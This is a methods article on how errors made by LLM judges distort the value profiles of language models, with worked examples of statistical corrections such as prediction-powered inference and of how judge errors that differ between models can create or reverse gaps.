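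The figure of 0.81 applies to the annotators, while the judge, which combines GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, reached a kappa of about 0.62 against labels that two people had agreed on. The sample was 160 texts from GPT-4o mini according to the appendix, but the main text gives 240. The researchers had also revised the judge's definitions after comparing its labels with the annotators', so agreement may be lower on texts not used in that comparison.

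The judge then labelled advice from Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, none of which contributed texts to either sample. The study found that reasoning before answering made advice match stated values less well in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen (by about 0.04 in F1) but slightly better in Gemini (by 0.02). Gemini may really be different, but a small change in the judge's errors between Gemini's answers with and without reasoning could also produce a difference of this size.

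*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the widest gap between judge and source models. GPT-4o scored answers by ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each question sets two values against each other. In one, an athlete is about to break a record when a rival collapses, which pits achievement against benevolence. For each of the two values, GPT-4o rated how closely the writer of the answer resembles a person who holds it, from 1 to 6, and the writer's attitude to it, from −2 to +2.

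Three data science undergraduates rated 150 of the answers. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 for resemblance and 0.74 for attitude, and with one another's at 0.76 for both. GPT-4o therefore agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves, which is a good result for such an old model. But the sample came from only six of the ten models and left out four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

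The correlations also pool the six models, so poor agreement on one of them could go unnoticed. With two values rated per answer, the sample averages 30 ratings per value, or five per value for each model, which is far too few to compare the judge's errors between models.

A second check did cover all ten. When the models rated themselves on questionnaire items, GPT-4o's scores for their responses correlated with the self-ratings at 0.87 on average. But the models were told to give a number from 1 to 6 and a short explanation. If GPT-4o was given the whole response, it could have achieved a high correlation by repeating the number. Even without the number, an explicit explanation of how well a value fits is much easier to score than advice to an athlete.

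Zhang and colleagues try to offset differences in style by subtracting each model's average score from all its scores. This works if the judge overrates or underrates a model by the same amount on every value. But the judge might score a model a full point too high on security only, perhaps because the model adds many warnings. If all ten values have equally many ratings, this error raises the model's average by 0.1. After the subtraction, the model's security scores are still 0.9 points too high, and its scores on the other nine values are 0.1 points too low.

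### Why comparisons between models are fragile

If a judge's error rates differ between two models, it can find a difference even when both models express a value equally often. Suppose models A and B each give 1,000 answers, and 20% of each model's answers express benevolence. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 on A's answers and 0.8 on B's. It would correctly label 160 answers from each model as benevolent, but wrongly label 80 more of A's and 160 more of B's, giving rates of 24% for A and 32% for B.

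| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that express benevolence | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 160 |
| False alarms | 80 | 160 |
| Reported share | 24% | 32% |

The judge's labels show a gap of eight percentage points where there is none. A significance test would not expose this error, because with 1,000 answers per model the gap is about four standard errors wide.

The same error rates can also reverse a real difference. If only 100 of B's 1,000 answers express benevolence, the judge finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. It reports 26% for B and 24% for A, although A expresses benevolence twice as often.

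If a judge's specificity is 0.9 on one model's answers and 0.8 on the other's, a check that mixes the answers would show about 0.85, which looks reassuring but hides the difference. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a researcher needs roughly 200 answers from each model that humans have labelled as not containing the value. Such a difference could easily arise from answer length, since answers of five and eleven sentences produced almost exactly these specificities in the example above.

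Comparisons within one model are safer, because many of the judge's errors affect both sets of answers equally. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to answer as someone on one side of a conflict, as someone on the other side, and with no role. The scores fell in the expected order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, and the average difference between the two roles was 2.46 on the six-point scale. Judge error is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent effect.

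Their comparison of questionnaire responses with conflict answers is less reliable, even though it also compares each model only with itself. Conformity fell by 0.99 points on average and tradition rose by 0.78. But the judge read a rating with a short explanation for the questionnaire and advice about a dilemma for the conflict answers, so its errors may have differed between the two tasks.

### Do judges favour their own family?

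A judge might also treat answers differently because they come from a related model. Earlier research found that models can recognise their own answers and are biased towards them, so Singh and colleagues never trained a judge on answers from the model it was based on. As a similar precaution, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge moral advice because it was not among the 17 models under study.

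Favouritism would be harder to notice in value labels than in quality ratings. A judge might label answers from its own model family as expressing benevolence more readily, or miss cases where they oppose benevolence. The closest evidence is fairly reassuring. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used Anthropic's Opus and a GPT model from OpenAI to classify the moral stance in the same free-text answers, some of them written by models from the same company as one of the judges. The judges disagreed on only 159 of the 22,741 answers that both scored (0.7%), and in each case one judge had found no clear stance. If one judge had strongly favoured its own family, the two would have disagreed more often.

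It is much harder to say which values a text expresses than whether it is for or against something, and judges disagree more about values. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 assigned short value terms to moral foundations. It matched a jury of three models on 89.7% of the terms where the jury was unanimous, but on only 60.6% of those where it was split. Such disagreement leaves more room for favouritism, although the study did not test for it. Recalculating results with a jury's labels is an easy safeguard against the quirks of a single judge. When the researchers did this, one of their two main findings held for every model.

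A direct test needs two judges and answers from both of their model families. Suppose a GPT judge finds benevolence in 50% of GPT answers and 40% of Qwen answers, while a Qwen judge finds it in 45% of each. At least one judge must be treating the families unequally, but only human labels can show which. Zhang and colleagues could have run such a test, because GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus both rated the 150 answers, some of which came from GPT and Qwen models. The agreement they report between the two judges (0.80 for resemblance and 0.77 for attitude) combines all the source models, so it can't show whether either judge treats the families unequally.

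### The same model as writer and judge

If a model interprets a value differently when writing and when judging, even its own answers could be unfamiliar to it. *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 158 principles on subjects such as physical safety and national harmony. For each principle, a model wrote about 100 short exchanges, each with a question and a response, under instructions to make roughly half of the responses comply with the principle and half violate it. The same model then judged each exchange without those instructions.

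Across 24 models, the share of cases in which the verdict matched the intended label ranged from 71.0% (Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct) to 99.8% (GPT-5.1 with Chinese prompts). The researchers audited 200 of the mismatches. In 82% of them, the text itself had missed its target, for instance because a model told to write a violation produced something harmless. The judge had reversed the correct label in only 15%. If the same proportions held for Qwen3-Next, the judge would have reversed the correct label in about 4% of all that model's cases. The 71.0% figure therefore may not mean that some models apply values quite differently in the two roles.

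High agreement can be misleading too. Qwen3-14B's judgments matched the intended labels of its own exchanges in 93.5% of cases, but only 9% of those exchanges were violations. When violations and compliant texts counted equally, agreement fell to 67.6%. A model will also agree with itself perfectly if it misunderstands a principle in the same way when writing and judging.

Wu and colleagues also tested models on texts that other models had written. Doubao-Seed 1.6 got 99.9% right on clear-cut exchanges but 86.1% on 710 exchanges that models had labelled inconsistently when judging their own work. Nearly all its errors on these harder exchanges were missed violations. It recognised 99.4% of the compliant responses but 72.7% of the violations, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed a similar pattern (98.0% and 74.4%). The reference labels came from three models that agreed with one another, so some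 of the apparent misses may be errors in the labels. If the pattern is real, a judge that is almost perfect on blatant violations will still make a model with subtler violations look more compliant than a model with blatant ones, even if both violate the principle equally often.

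## Correcting a judge's figures with a small human-labelled sample

A researcher can still estimate reliably how often a model expresses a value when the judge makes many errors, as long as they know how far those errors shift the total on the texts under study. To measure this shift, people label a random sample of those texts without seeing the judge's labels, and the researcher uses the differences between the human and judge labels to correct the judge's figure for all the texts. The sample has to be random so that it also includes texts the judge did not flag.

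A small human-labelled sample can correct a judge's totals, but not its individual labels. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 answers express benevolence, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 2,400. A correction can bring the total back to about 2,000, but it doesn't identify the 800 answers the judge flagged wrongly or the 400 it missed.

### Inverting the judge's error rates

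The formula for the rate that a judge reports also works backwards. Solved for the true prevalence, it becomes

estimated prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, the corrected figure is (0.24 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14/0.70, or 20%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

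*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. On 164 pairs with reference labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then corrected its figures for 65,704 pairs, assuming that these error rates hold for all of them. Whenever GPT-5.4 labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative number, which they replaced with zero. That cut-off is based on only three false alarms, so the true false alarm rate could easily be 1% or 8%. For a rare value, this uncertainty could be larger than the prevalence.

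The denominator measures how well the judge separates texts with the value from texts without it. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. As it approaches zero, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate. Suppose 20% of texts contain the value and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, so it flags 52% of texts. With these exact rates, the formula returns 20%. But if the specificity measured in the sample is 0.53, the formula returns 38%, and if it is 0.47, the formula returns −14%. Deviations of three points are normal even when 240 of the sampled texts lack the value.

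The correction also fails if the judge never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking conversations between customers and automated agents flagged no defects in one batch where people confirmed 23. The formula can't return an estimate above zero when the observed rate is zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a method that doesn't need the two error rates. For an average, it is

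estimate = judge's mean over all texts + mean of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose a judge finds a value in 24% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300 of those answers, people find it in 19% and the judge in 23%. The judge's figure is 4 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 24 − 4 = 20%.

This works because a random sample has, on average, the same mean error as the full set, so subtracting the sample's mean error from the judge's figure removes the bias. It works whatever causes the errors, even if they are more common in some texts than in others. But the judge has to be independent of the sample. If researchers revise the prompt until it fits the 300 human labels, the judge's error will be smaller on those texts than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

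The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the sample (21 false alarms and 9 misses), the variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984. The standard error is then

√(0.0984/300 + 0.24 × 0.76/10,000) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The human labels alone would give √(0.19 × 0.81/300), or about 2.3 points.

A tuned version gives the judge less influence when its labels are less informative:

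estimate = human mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean over all texts − judge's mean on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that with a suitable λ, the variance is never larger than with the human labels alone. The best λ in the example is about 0.64. The table shows each method's results on the same 300 labelled answers.

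| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24.0% | 0.4 |
| Human labels alone | 19.0% | 2.3 |
| Inverted error rates | 20.3% | 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20.0% | 1.9 |
| Tuned version | 19.6% | 1.6 |

The judge's uncorrected figure has the smallest standard error because that error doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Correcting the figure by inverting the judge's error rates is slightly less precise here than using the human labels alone. The tuned correction is as precise as about 580 human labels alone, so adding the judge nearly doubles the effective sample size.

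The untuned version can make the estimate less precise when a value is rare. Suppose people find humility in 6 of the 300 answers, and the judge disagrees with them on 30, nearly all of them false alarms. The estimate from the human labels alone has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and the untuned correction raises it to about 1.8. Since most values are absent from most texts, the tuned version is the safer default for a value profile. Both versions also work for numerical scores, such as +1 for an answer that adheres to a value and −1 for one that opposes it.

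In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and kept a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of chatbots, as the human sample. Both judges were weak, with denominators between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random samples, the tuned version's 90% intervals contained the true share of wins about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Inverting the error rates gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true share.

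Chen and colleagues don't report intervals based on the human votes alone. By the standard formula, these would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges' labels seem to have added no precision. A correction can remove the bias from a weak judge's figures, but it can't add information that the labels lack.

### A separate sample for each source model

Lee and colleagues show that one labelled sample can be reused to correct the figures for every source model by inverting the judge's error rates, if those errors depend only on whether the value is present and not on who wrote the text. Even then, the sample can't be reused this way with prediction-powered inference, because the correction it adds also depends on how common the value is. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on every model's answers. If 60% of an older model's answers express a value, the judge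 reports 52%, so the correction is +8 points. For a newer model whose true share is 20%, the judge reports 24%, and adding the same 8 points would give 32%. Inverting the error rates would give the correct 20%.

That condition fails for models A and B from the earlier example, because the judge's specificity is lower on B's answers. Both models have a true benevolence share of 20%, but their reported shares are 24% for A and 32% for B. If a researcher measures the error rates on A's answers and uses them to correct both figures, the results are 20% for A and 31.4% for B, which widens the false gap from 8 points to more than 11. Correcting B's figure with B's own specificity gives 20% for B too.

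Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Mistral Large judged whether two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered biology questions correctly. The questions had known answers, so Fiedler could check each method against the truth. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a denominator of 0.09) and did better on Qwen's (0.38).

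| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverted error rates, shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverted error rates, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the shared sample made a wrong conclusion much worse, with an interval that still made it look reliable. Only the tuned method with separate samples put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly misses the true value. All these figures come from a single split of the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets, so an unlucky sample may partly explain the errors.

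Finding no significant difference in the judge's error rates between models isn't enough to justify sharing a sample. On mathematics questions, the judge's denominators for the two models were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate samples and the tuned method gave a difference of −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference.

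Labelling a separate sample of 300 answers for each of the 33 models on the Value Compass platform would mean reading 9,900 answers and checking each for ten values. Even then, if each model's share has a standard error of 1.9 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a researcher couldn't reliably detect gaps smaller than about five points. Fiedler recommends that researchers report the judge's error rates for each model and make weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models.

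### How often a judge's errors change a conclusion

Comparing two models' value profiles means testing whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such tests reach the wrong conclusion when a language model supplies the labels. They took 37 labelling tasks from earlier social science research, including political ideology, hate speech and politeness, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one human labels supported.

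When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one in 26% of tests. When human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of tests and reversed it in 4%. Baumann and colleagues weight the two cases equally, so the overall risk of a wrong conclusion is (26 + 32 + 4)/2, or 31%. The risk was 50% for models with about a billion parameters, close to the 53% for random labels.

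These models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks used a value system. The measure is also strict. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the conclusion counts as wrong, although the two results are nearly the same. Wrong conclusions were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the risk approached 70%, but they also occurred well away from it.

High accuracy didn't prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Neither high agreement among annotators nor a pass on the alternative annotator test reliably indicated that the conclusions would hold. This may be because these checks count errors, while a comparison between groups depends on whether the errors fall equally on both.

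Researchers can also get the result they want by trying several judges. Baumann and colleagues found that in 94% of the cases without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. The team recommends that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

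Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections that combine human and model labels on the same principle as prediction-powered inference. One of them, confidence-driven inference, has people label more of the texts the model probably got wrong, then weights each text to offset its higher or lower chance of selection. With 100 human labels, it kept the rate of false differences at about the intended 5%. The rate was about 10% with 100 human labels alone, and 30% or more when human labels were added to the model's without a correction.

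However, the corrections caused many more real differences to be missed. The rate of missed or reversed differences rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any combination of human and model labels.

That result seems to conflict with the guarantee that a tuned correction does no worse than human labels alone. But the guarantee assumes the best weight, which researchers have to estimate from the sample, and some corrections in the study weren't tuned this way. Some of the datasets were also small. If people have already labelled 1,000 of 1,500 texts, a judge's labels for the other 500 add little information. A researcher with 100,000 model answers and an accurate judge might gain more, but the study is a good reason to also calculate the estimate from human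 labels alone, and to use the judge only if it makes the interval narrower.

### When more than one label is defensible

Before testing the models, Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed rule. When texts are labelled for values, removing the disputed ones would discard much of the data, and the rule chosen to settle disagreements can affect the result more than the correction does.

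In the earlier example with five readers, the share of answers expressing benevolence was 0%, 16% or 40%, depending on how the researcher combined their labels. If a judge reported 24%, prediction-powered inference with a large sample would correct this to roughly the figure given by the rule chosen for combining labels. The standard error would be small in all three cases, because it measures only sampling variation.

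*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a single rater considers more than one label reasonable. Most labelling tasks force the rater to pick one. People and automated judges may tend to choose differently, in which case their labels differ even if both would accept either label.

This can lead a researcher to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people label 100 answers for humility and consider both "present" and "absent" defensible for 30 of them. When forced to choose, they always pick "absent" for those 30. Judge A also picks "absent" for the 30 but gets 10 of the other 70 wrong. Judge B picks "present" for the 30 and gets all of the other 70 right. Judge A matches people on 90% of the answers and judge B on only 70%, even though all of judge B's labels are defensible.

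Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected with the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows how much can depend on the unclear cases. Five older models judged whether online comments were toxic. The human labels were forced choices, and one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's decisions about whether to allow a comment in 61% of cases, and Mistral Small did so in 6%. If 40% would have, Claude matched them in 42% of cases and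 Mistral in 100%. Mistral probably flagged nearly everything, which is right only if nearly every comment counts as toxic. Because the 40% was an assumption, the example shows that the ranking can reverse but not which ranking is correct.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that their findings also cast doubt on prediction-powered inference, because it relies on the same human labels. The method still gives valid estimates of what people would have answered if they had labelled every text by the same procedure, but a forced answer may not be what the researcher wants to know. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't be used to work out how often raters would have accepted both labels, even if the raters never make mistakes.

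A simple remedy is to add an option such as "both are reasonable" to the labelling task. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per text with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The option also lets a researcher correct a value profile in two ways, either counting only the clear cases or including the debatable ones. Suppose people label 300 sampled answers and find that "present" is the only reasonable label for 12% and that both labels are reasonable for another 10%. The judge marks the value as present in 23% of the sample and 24% of all answers. The corrected share is 24 + 12 − 23 = 13% for clear cases only, and 24 + 22 − 23 = 23% with debatable cases included. Labelling more answers would not close this ten-point gap, though a clearer definition of the value might.
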